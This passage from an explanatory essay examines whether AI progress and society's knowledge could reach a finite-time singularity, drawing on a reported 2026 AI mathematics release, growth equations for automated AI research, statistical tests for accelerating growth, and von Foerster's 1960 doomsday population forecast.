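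Sharov and Gordon explain the gap in economic terms. Investors direct money to whichever industry seems to be holding the others back, and that industry grows very fast while it is the bottleneck. Once its product is cheap and plentiful, more of it makes little difference, and something else becomes the bottleneck. The fastest technology of the day is therefore an unrepresentative case to extrapolate from. For civilisation as a whole, Sharov and Gordon forecast plain exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 20 years and no singularity.

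Their warning applies to some of Heylighen's evidence. He estimates that information travelled about 100 billion times faster in his day than by mounted courier two centuries earlier, and cites this as a sign of super-exponential growth. People's knowledge clearly did not grow by the same factor.

The figure of 20 years is less convincing. Publications and patents are proxies for different things, which is presumably why their doubling times differ. There is no obvious reason why a number between the two should describe a civilisation. Sharov and Gordon also thought that computing was no longer the key factor in most applications and that further progress in it would be less revolutionary than before. That view has not held up well, because more computing power helped make today's AI possible.

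The general argument can hold even if one example is bad, but it depends on AI being one technology among many. Sharov and Gordon expected each new technology to create work for the people who operate it, so people would always be the ones to deal with the next bottleneck. An AI system that could do research might deal with each bottleneck in turn. Its progress would depend on how many of them can be solved by thinking.

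### Four senses of "society's knowledge"

"Society's knowledge" can mean at least four things. Recorded knowledge is anything somebody could look up. Verified knowledge is what a person or computer has checked. Understood knowledge is what at least one living person can explain and apply to a new case. Knowledge in use is what people rely on to do something they otherwise couldn't.

Each of the four has its own stock and growth rate, so the same event can add a great deal to one and nothing to another. A false result published in a journal, for example, adds only to recorded knowledge. The four are also not successive stages, since a potter may use a technique nobody has written down, and most people who use satellite navigation could not explain how it works.

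### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the paid ChatGPT Pro service. The results are hard to dispute as evidence of progress in AI capability, since AI systems had struggled with school word problems five years earlier.

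The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros still in question on the central line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver of the strip, but the model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," said Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

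| Sense of knowledge | The whole release, by 10 October | The zeta result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 722 papers, three of them since withdrawn | One paper of 199 pages |
| Verified | A computer had checked the main results of 300 manuscripts | Yes, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check |
| Understood | Very little, with months of reading ahead | In outline, by some specialists |
| In use | Some papers already built on others | In further proofs, with no practical use |

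Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives the proportion verified as 300 out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The proportion of problems verified may differ, because several manuscripts can deal with the same problem.

The checking used Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This shows that the proof is correct for the statement typed in, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet done so for the whole collection. Confirming the match is easy for the zeta result because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. Other cases take more work. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether one procedure could tell which equations have fractional solutions, relies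 on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who checks it has to check those too.

Understanding lagged furthest behind. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' first responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had learned many new facts but would need a while to digest the papers. Henry Wilton expected months of work on the problems he cared about, and thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly. Within days, however, Roman Sauer had recognised one of his own techniques, which the model had used to solve two problems he considered as far apart as they could be.

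The zeta result also shows why counting results is a poor way to measure a stock of knowledge. In November, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made at least the part about the zeta function redundant, since that part follows from the full hypothesis. A count of verified theorems still rises by one for each result.

### Whether a checked proof counts as knowledge

The argument about understanding had begun before the October release. On 11 September, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reported that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The signatories called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual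 understanding.

The signatories reasoned that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because mathematicians could not solve one without it. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine supplies the solution and nobody discusses and simplifies it, the number of solved problems rises, but understanding may not. The signatories feared that the mass production of "true/false" statements could even "destroy fertile ground", since people develop their skills by working on open problems.

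This view of mathematics is older than the technology. Collas (2026) quotes the topologist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding".

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for counting a checked proof as knowledge. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood. A machine's formally verified proof therefore gives them another result they can use. He also thinks that finding out what is true has value even if no one can follow the reasons.

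Nguyen's main precedent is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. This precedent supports him only in part, because different people understood different pieces of the proof, so the mathematical community understood it collectively, much as Wikipedia's contributors together cover more than any one of them could. If a machine writes a proof and nobody reads it, not even the community as a whole understands it. For now, such a proof is only verified knowledge that other people can safely build on.

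In the same post, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but applied the complaint to the mathematics profession itself. Universities count papers when they hire, and journals compete for results. Mathematicians treated output as a proxy for understanding long before machines became good at producing results.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, disagreed with the ranking itself. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both and doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. In his view, what mathematics gained in October depends partly on what a mathematician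 wanted from it.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the machines proved important theorems, but people disagree about whether something counts as knowledge if no person understands it. Society's knowledge grew sharply in October if it includes whatever its machines can reliably establish, but most of the growth was still to come if it includes only what people understand.

### How AI could accelerate without society's knowledge

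In the hypothetical locked-room case, a superhuman machine adds nothing to society's knowledge because nobody uses it. Less extreme cases are easy to imagine, because a discovery must pass several bottlenecks that a more capable machine doesn't automatically remove.

Experiments are the hardest part to speed up, because faster thinking doesn't make cells divide or patients recover any sooner. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster would shorten it to slightly more than six months, and even faster thinking could not get it down to exactly six. The system could also help by designing better experiments or making some of them unnecessary. How far thinking can replace other inputs is a question for economists.

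Verification is a smaller obstacle in mathematics than almost anywhere else, because a computer can do most of it. It is also becoming easier. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that AI's ability to put proofs into checkable form was changing the field. Checking a claim about a new drug, by contrast, takes a trial, which is another experiment.

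Human attention limits how much people can understand. If AI produces 400 important theorems this year, 800 next year and 1,600 the year after, and mathematicians can digest 400 a year, they will understand 1,200 of the 2,800 after three years, or 43%. Verified knowledge will have accelerated, while understood knowledge will have grown at a constant rate. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand major results produced by AI, which may somewhat increase how many theorems mathematicians can digest each year. AI tutors might increase it more. But if the number of new theorems keeps doubling every year, the share that people understand will keep falling unless their capacity to learn doubles as well.

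Even a result that people understand may take years to come into use. Heylighen notes that mobile phones and the web appeared at about the same time, yet outside the United States phones spread much faster, because they cost less than a computer and were easier to learn. He expects such delays to shrink as progress accelerates. But part of the delay comes from price, training and infrastructure, and faster invention doesn't by itself lower prices.

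### How society's knowledge could accelerate without better AI

If Heylighen's model is right, society's knowledge has already accelerated without AI. The model's equations fit population growth from 500 BC to 1962, and for almost all of that period AI contributed nothing. Having more people, with more technology to build on, was enough to speed up growth. Giving many more people today a good education and access to what others have found out could have a similar effect, even if no machine improved.

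Society's knowledge could also accelerate after AI has stopped improving. If nobody could ever build a better model than the best one of 2026, companies could still run more copies of it and apply it to new problems. Engineers could find uses for theorems that have so far only been recorded, and teachers could turn the October papers into textbooks. Knowledge in the third and fourth senses might then grow fastest after AI capability had levelled off.

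## How to tell a coming singularity from ordinary fast growth

AI capability and society's knowledge could both grow faster every year without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. To tell whether a quantity is heading for a finite-time singularity, you need a rule that relates how fast it is rising to its current level. Recent models of an intelligence explosion commonly use dA/dt = kA^r, which gives exponential growth when r is 1 and hyperbolic growth when r is above 1. Ord starts from this equation but thinks it makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

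### How AI labour could push r above 1

The exponent r combines several facts about research that economists usually keep separate. Their standard equation comes from the economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β is above 0 because of the "fishing-out" effect: researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones take more effort.

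With a fixed number of researchers, the yearly improvement in technology is proportional to its current level raised to the power 1 − β, which is less than 1, so its growth rate keeps falling. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and technology's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times theirs. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.8 and the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, technology improves by 1.5% a year. Jones proposed his model because earlier ones implied that a larger research effort would raise the growth rate, a prediction that did not match the record of industrial economies.

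The picture changes if AI systems can do the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), A stands for how efficiently AI uses computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

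dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then when efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 52% and the greater difficulty of new ideas lowers it by 24%. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.8 instead, the growth rate falls by about 13%, and growth keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

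Ord points out that this is really a model of a "labour explosion", in which there are ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Other feedback loops can add to r. Davidson and colleagues include an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

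Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to add such loops together. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose making algorithms 1% more efficient makes AI 0.5% more capable, and making AI 1% more capable speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%. The loop's strength is the product of the two, 0.4. If better algorithms also help directly with finding the next ones, with a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9. This is below 1, the level above which growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs.

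### When growth reaches infinity

Nothing about research guarantees that progress depends on a fixed power of A. Ord therefore lets it depend on A in any way at all, writing dA/dt = f(A). A small step upwards of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity in finite time if this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero at every level from the starting point up, so that growth never stops. For f(A) = 0.1A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 10, so A reaches infinity after ten years. For f(A) = 0.1A, the integral is infinite, so A grows exponentially but stays finite at all times.

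The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two cases. Suppose dA/dt = 0.1A log A, using the natural logarithm, and A starts at 10. A then squares about every seven years, reaching 100 after seven years, 10,000 after 14 and 100 million after 21. The number of zeros doubles each time, so after 70 years A has about a thousand zeros. This growth is doubly exponential, which is super-exponential, but A remains finite at all times.

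If the rate of growth is proportional to a fixed power of A, A^r, then growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1, so any super-exponential growth leads to a finite-time singularity. This link comes from the choice of formula. If the rate is proportional to A log A instead, A grows super-exponentially but remains finite at every point in time. The economists Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. They separate a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

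The range of growth rates between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, though. Even f(A) = A(log A)^1.01 is fast enough to reach infinity in finite time. There would have to be a particular reason for the rate to be A log A, and Ord suggests one. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from one another, the total is A log A. Kurzweil had made much the same argument about computer networks, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But Sandberg noticed that Kurzweil's doubly exponential model takes the growth of computing resources as given. If greater knowledge also made those resources grow faster, the model would again produce a finite-time singularity.

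### Why the length of each round matters

All these equations treat progress as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Real feedback happens in rounds, and each round takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, because that is how long it takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. In AI development, one round can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and considers it the neglected part of the theory.

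Suppose every round takes a year and adds A² to A. In the continuous equation, this rule gives a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. In yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it remains finite after any number of years because only finitely many rounds fit in and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if each round adds a finite amount larger than A², or if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

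The doubling time can approach zero even when no singularity is coming. In this example the generation time is always a year, but A doubles about every 2.2 months in the fourth year and about every 1.1 months in the fifth.

According to Ord's theorem, when progress comes in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Large gains therefore cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. For example, rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, at about 101 years.

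He illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If A starts at 1 in both, the first process completes four rounds in 25 months, after which A has more than 600 digits. In the second, A has grown by about 69 after fifty years. So knowing whether a process has a singularity ahead can be little help in predicting how fast it will grow during anyone's lifetime.

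A simple case that meets both conditions goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, AI systems take over improving computer chips, and each time chips double in speed, the AI systems running on them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. The times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

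The tenth doubling in this series takes less than a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. Nobody can design chips, build them and put them to work in two minutes. If no round can take less than a month, the doubling time stops shrinking after five doublings, when chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is exponential growth, even though it multiplies speed by 4,096 each year.

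Solomonoff's own calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous and included spending on AI. He assumed that computing power per dollar would double every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and faster as AI added to their effective number. If a year's spending at starting prices buys AI equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

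Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. They range from decades for developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, through months for training a new model, to seconds for rewriting the software around a model. The shortest generations change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of things to improve. Bigger gains don't make generations shorter either, a point that *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also makes. More capable models may even need longer validation.

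Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit using a model with a time lag instead of separate rounds. The paper defines a reproduction number for AI progress, by analogy with an epidemic. This number compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further progress has become. Improvements build on themselves if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A company's advantage from one improvement can grow by at most a factor of that number per development cycle, however much money and computing power the company adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the advantage can at most double every six months.

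### How the choice of scale changes the curve

The equations treat A as a number with a definite meaning. But even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they could still assign the numbers in many ways.

The clearest case is chess, where players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. (Draws complicate this slightly.) Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points each decade. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. In the growth equation, r is 0 for the rating and 1 for the odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either scale.

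Changing the scale of measurement can create a singularity. Suppose an AI system gets half its tasks right and its accuracy rises by five percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 75% | 4 |
| 9 | 95% | 20 |
| 9.9 | 99.5% | 200 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column is a straight line, while the right-hand column is a perfect hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10. That infinity only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on this set of tasks. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that disappears if you measure differently. They eventually found that the infinity in the original equations at the edge of a black hole was also a coordinate singularity. Ord warns that the time horizon, a popular measure of AI capability based on the length of tasks a system can complete,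 behaves somewhat like the time between failures.

A finite-time singularity survives many changes of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one has a finite-time singularity, the other has one on the same date. Similar measures need not share super-exponential growth. The logarithm of a doubly exponential quantity grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. The two measures in the table are not similar, because accuracy stops at 100%. A generation time in months is also the same on every scale of capability, which makes it an unusually robust measure.

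The claim that "AI progress is super-exponential" is incomplete without the scale used to measure progress. A claim about a finite-time singularity depends less on the scale, but anyone making it still has to specify what would become infinite and whether that would matter.

### Testing growth curves against data

One way to compare growth curves with a record of past levels is to regress the growth rate on the level, by plotting one against the other and fitting a line. If the level A follows dA/dt = kA^r, its growth rate is kA^(r−1), so on logarithmic axes the points lie along a line with a slope of r − 1. A flat line means exponential growth and a rising one means hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate goes from 2% to 2.3% when the level doubles, and to 2.65% when it doubles again, the slope is 0.2 and r is 1.2. According to Sandberg, the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate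 of the world's population had historically been proportional to the population, which corresponds to an r of 2.

The weakness of this method is that the growth rates come from the same imperfect figures as the levels. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% a year, from 100 to 110 to 121, but someone records the middle value as 105. That error of less than 5% makes the growth rate appear to triple, from 5% in the first year to about 15% in the second.

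A rising growth rate does not prove a singularity either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and three trillion times after two, but it remains finite on every date.

The line also doesn't show why growth sped up. If research spending rose along with the level, the slope would include the effect of that spending. Burtsev likewise points out that in AI, extra money and computing power can produce fast progress without any self-amplification, and that a process that has just begun to amplify itself may be too slow to notice.

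Another method is to fit several formulas to the whole record and see which comes closest. Adding an adjustable number, or parameter, to a formula can only improve its best fit, since the curve can then follow more of the accidental bumps. Statisticians therefore penalize each parameter. Under the Akaike information criterion, an extra parameter is justified only if it makes the observed data about 2.7 times as probable. Under the stricter Bayesian information criterion, the required factor is the square root of the number of observations, which is ten for a hundred observations.

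Statistical penalties for extra parameters treat a plain exponential and a plain hyperbola equally, because each has two. A hyperbola with an adjustable exponent has three, and a series of exponentials with dates for switching between them has more, so both incur larger penalties. The usual penalties assume that the errors in different years are unrelated. Historical estimates rarely meet this assumption, because scholars often fill gaps by drawing a smooth line between two known values, so a hundred figures may contain only as much evidence as ten. The penalties also ignore any formulas that a researcher tried and dropped. Sandberg warns of biased model selection by people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity.

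Forecasting is a harder test to pass by accident. You fit each curve to the record up to some year and see which one best predicts the years after it. If something grows steadily at 4% a year, a hyperbola that matches its current level and growth rate reaches infinity in 25 years. A new hyperbola fitted the same way ten years later also reaches infinity 25 years from then. If the predicted date keeps moving later like this, growth is exponential. The most famous hyperbola, for world population, failed a forecasting test when growth fell below the curve after about 1970.

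Growth may also have jumped from one constant rate to another, in which case no smooth curve is right. To test for such a break, researchers can fit one trend to the years before a given date and another to the years after, then check whether the two trends fit better than a single trend by more than chance would explain. They should choose the date for reasons outside the data, such as the release of a new technology. A researcher who tries twenty dates and reports the best one is very likely to find a "break" in pure noise, unless the test corrects for the number of dates tried. Even a real break from 2% to 4% growth is a change from one exponential to another, so it does not alone show that a singularity is coming.

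None of these methods can do much with early data. Compare an exponential that starts at 1 and grows at 1% a year with a hyperbola that has the same start and reaches infinity in year 100:

| Year t | Exponential: e^(t/100) | Hyperbola: 1/(1 − t/100) | Hyperbola divided by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 80 | 2.23 | 5 | 2.25 |
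| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 37 |

After twenty years the curves are only 2% apart, and in practice they are even harder to distinguish, because you don't know the exponential's growth rate in advance and would choose the one that fits best. An exponential growing at 1.12% a year matches the hyperbola at the start and in year 20, and is never more than about 0.6% away in between. Few measures of technology or knowledge are that accurate. By year 50 the gap between these two curves is about 14%, which good data would reveal, but half the time to the singularity has then passed.

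### What local measurements cannot settle

Even perfect data would not solve the problem, because whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite depends on f at every level up to infinity, and measurements stop at some finite level. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the formula, local measurements can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out.

A change in the growth rule can prevent a singularity or cause one. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A². The data trace an exact hyperbola for 9.9 years, until A reaches 100. If the rule then changes to dA/dt = 10A, growth becomes exponential and A stays finite at every later time. Suppose instead that A follows dA/dt = 0.1A until it has increased a millionfold, which takes 138 years. Every test during that period would correctly show exponential growth. But if the feedback then strengthens so that the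 speed of growth rises with the square of A, A becomes infinite ten years later.

There are good reasons to expect such changes in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while because AI is improving one part of a process, and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use 50 units of computing power each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Elasticity measured early in the spurt could be above 1, but it couldn't be used to predict whether or when the spurt would end.

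In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) are much more optimistic than Ord about testing, and say their results offer a way to "certify or preclude singularity in practice". They use the same integral condition, named after William Osgood, and propose plotting the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic axes. A slope above 1 would point to runaway growth, and a slope of 1 or less would count against it.

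Their mathematics supports this only if the relationship holds at every later level of capability, which past data cannot show. The chess example also shows that rescaling test errors while preserving their order can move the slope from 0 to 1, although Jafari and colleagues say that no such rescaling changes it. Their proposed capability score measures how far errors have fallen towards a floor that no system can get below, so if the floor is right, the score has a maximum and can never become infinite.

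A test of this kind could work if, for example, r is the same at every level, because a good enough estimate of r would then show whether a singularity is coming. That is a large assumption, and it becomes less believable the further it extends beyond the data. Ruling out a singularity is easier than confirming one, because a single permanent limit is enough. If A has a ceiling, or if no round of AI development can ever take less than an hour, there is no finite-time singularity, however large the gains look now. Engineers can at least argue about the minimum length of a round based on how training and chip-making work.

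Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how far and how quickly generation times can fall. Governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times. Small differences near the border lead to completely different futures, but all measures of intelligence are rough, so nobody will be able to tell which side the process is on if the estimates come out close to the border.

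### Why a model can be useful even if it fails before infinity

Some economists avoid the problem by ruling out formulas that produce infinities. Sandberg describes one such argument about the growth of knowledge. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date, and if r is below 1, it started from nothing at a finite past date. The economists rejected both as implausible, which left only exponential growth, with r exactly 1. Sandberg replies that this argument requires a simplified model to hold for all time, which is unreasonable to expect.

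Such a model can correctly predict a lot of growth before it breaks down. If each round takes at least one month, Solomonoff's series gives the right chip speed for nearly four years, through a 32-fold improvement. Extending the original doubling time of two years would have predicted less than a fourfold improvement over the same period. Solomonoff did not believe in the end point of his equations. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11 years before it.

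Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if it runs into limits. Human research first produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once generation times cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the second phase well, but not the later ones. A shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks could set the ceiling far below perfect intelligence.

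Fast growth without a singularity is also worth worrying about. If AI only made research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape and would not reach infinity at a finite date, but society would have one year to deal with each decade's worth of progress.

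## Tests on the long history of population, output and inventions

World population has a longer record than almost any other measure that could show accelerating progress. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to that record and found a finite-time singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so anyone can compare the full forecast with what happened.

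### A hyperbola for the human population

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist interested in cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), led the work on *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). The paper begins with species that follow a logistic curve, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. As the flies multiply, they compete for food, and the population levels off. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. Extra people might make that player stronger, in which case the growth rate would rise with the population instead of falling.

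They expressed this idea as

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where K is another constant and τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite.

To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

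N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.990

with τ counted back from the date 2026.87. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people, which is the case r = 2 in the general growth equation. A population that follows this formula always doubles in about half the time it has left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take 34 years and the one after that 17.

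The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, giving a range from May 2021 to May 2032, centered on mid-November 2026. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a report in *Science*, von Foerster chose a Friday the thirteenth near the middle of the range that was also his birthday.

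Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If this is right, it supports a hyperbola more strongly than the close fit does, because with exponential growth each new fit would have moved the date further into the future. The formula does worse for the distant past, since it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

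### How well it forecast

In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) takes from Our World in Data the years in which the population passed each doubling since the first billion. The right-hand column shows when the formula reaches the same population sizes.

| Population | Year reached | Year according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1805 | 1838 |
| 2 billion | 1926 | 1933 |
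| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2003 |

The real population was ahead of the formula in 1974 and stayed ahead for another two decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 check, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. MacEachern (2026), in *Scientists Once Calculated the Date of Doomsday*, writes that the formula began to fail around 1993, after doing better than most demographers during the 1970s and 1980s.

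After that it failed badly, giving over 25 billion people for 2020 and about 205 billion for the first day of 2026. The actual population is now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

The growth rate would have given an earlier warning that the formula was failing than the population total did. In 1974 the formula required growth of 1.9% a year, rising every year after that. The population then took 48 years to double, an average growth rate of only about 1.45% a year. But in 1974 it was six years ahead of the formula's schedule, so slower growth took about twenty years to erase that lead.

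Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart reports that annual births fell from 32 per thousand people in 1960 to 16 today, and that the average woman now has 2.2 children instead of five. Growth is now slower than exponential because the growth rate falls every year, although Hart describes the two doublings of 48 years each as a return to "merely exponential growth". Forecasters expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion late this century.

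Demographers had objected at once that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This rules out an infinite population, but it was no reason to distrust the formula's figures for 1980, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, joked in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, but that took about thirty years.

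The stated error of 5.5 years was probably too small, though. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, points out that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Between the time of Christ and 1958, the population grows 28-fold under the original formula and 23-fold under the alternative. Nobody knows the ancient population well enough to choose between them. The original formula implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while estimates collected by the US Census Bureau for the year 1 range from 170 million to 400 million.

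### How seriously the authors meant it

According to the paper's subtitle, the population will approach infinity on this date "if it grows as it has grown" in the last two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed to stop this growth with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate has since fallen by about that much, though without a central mechanism.

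Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, draws on his conversations with von Foerster to say that the doomsday paper was tongue-in-cheek, and that its larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems able to regulate themselves. In 1960, however, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the equations as "earnest and scholarly", and the authors gave readers some reason to think so. They expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors defended it vigorously. They probably took the trend seriously and meant the exact day as a joke.

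Other people took the formula at face value. MacEachern found it in 1963 testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, where a chemical industry witness used it to argue for pesticides, and in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

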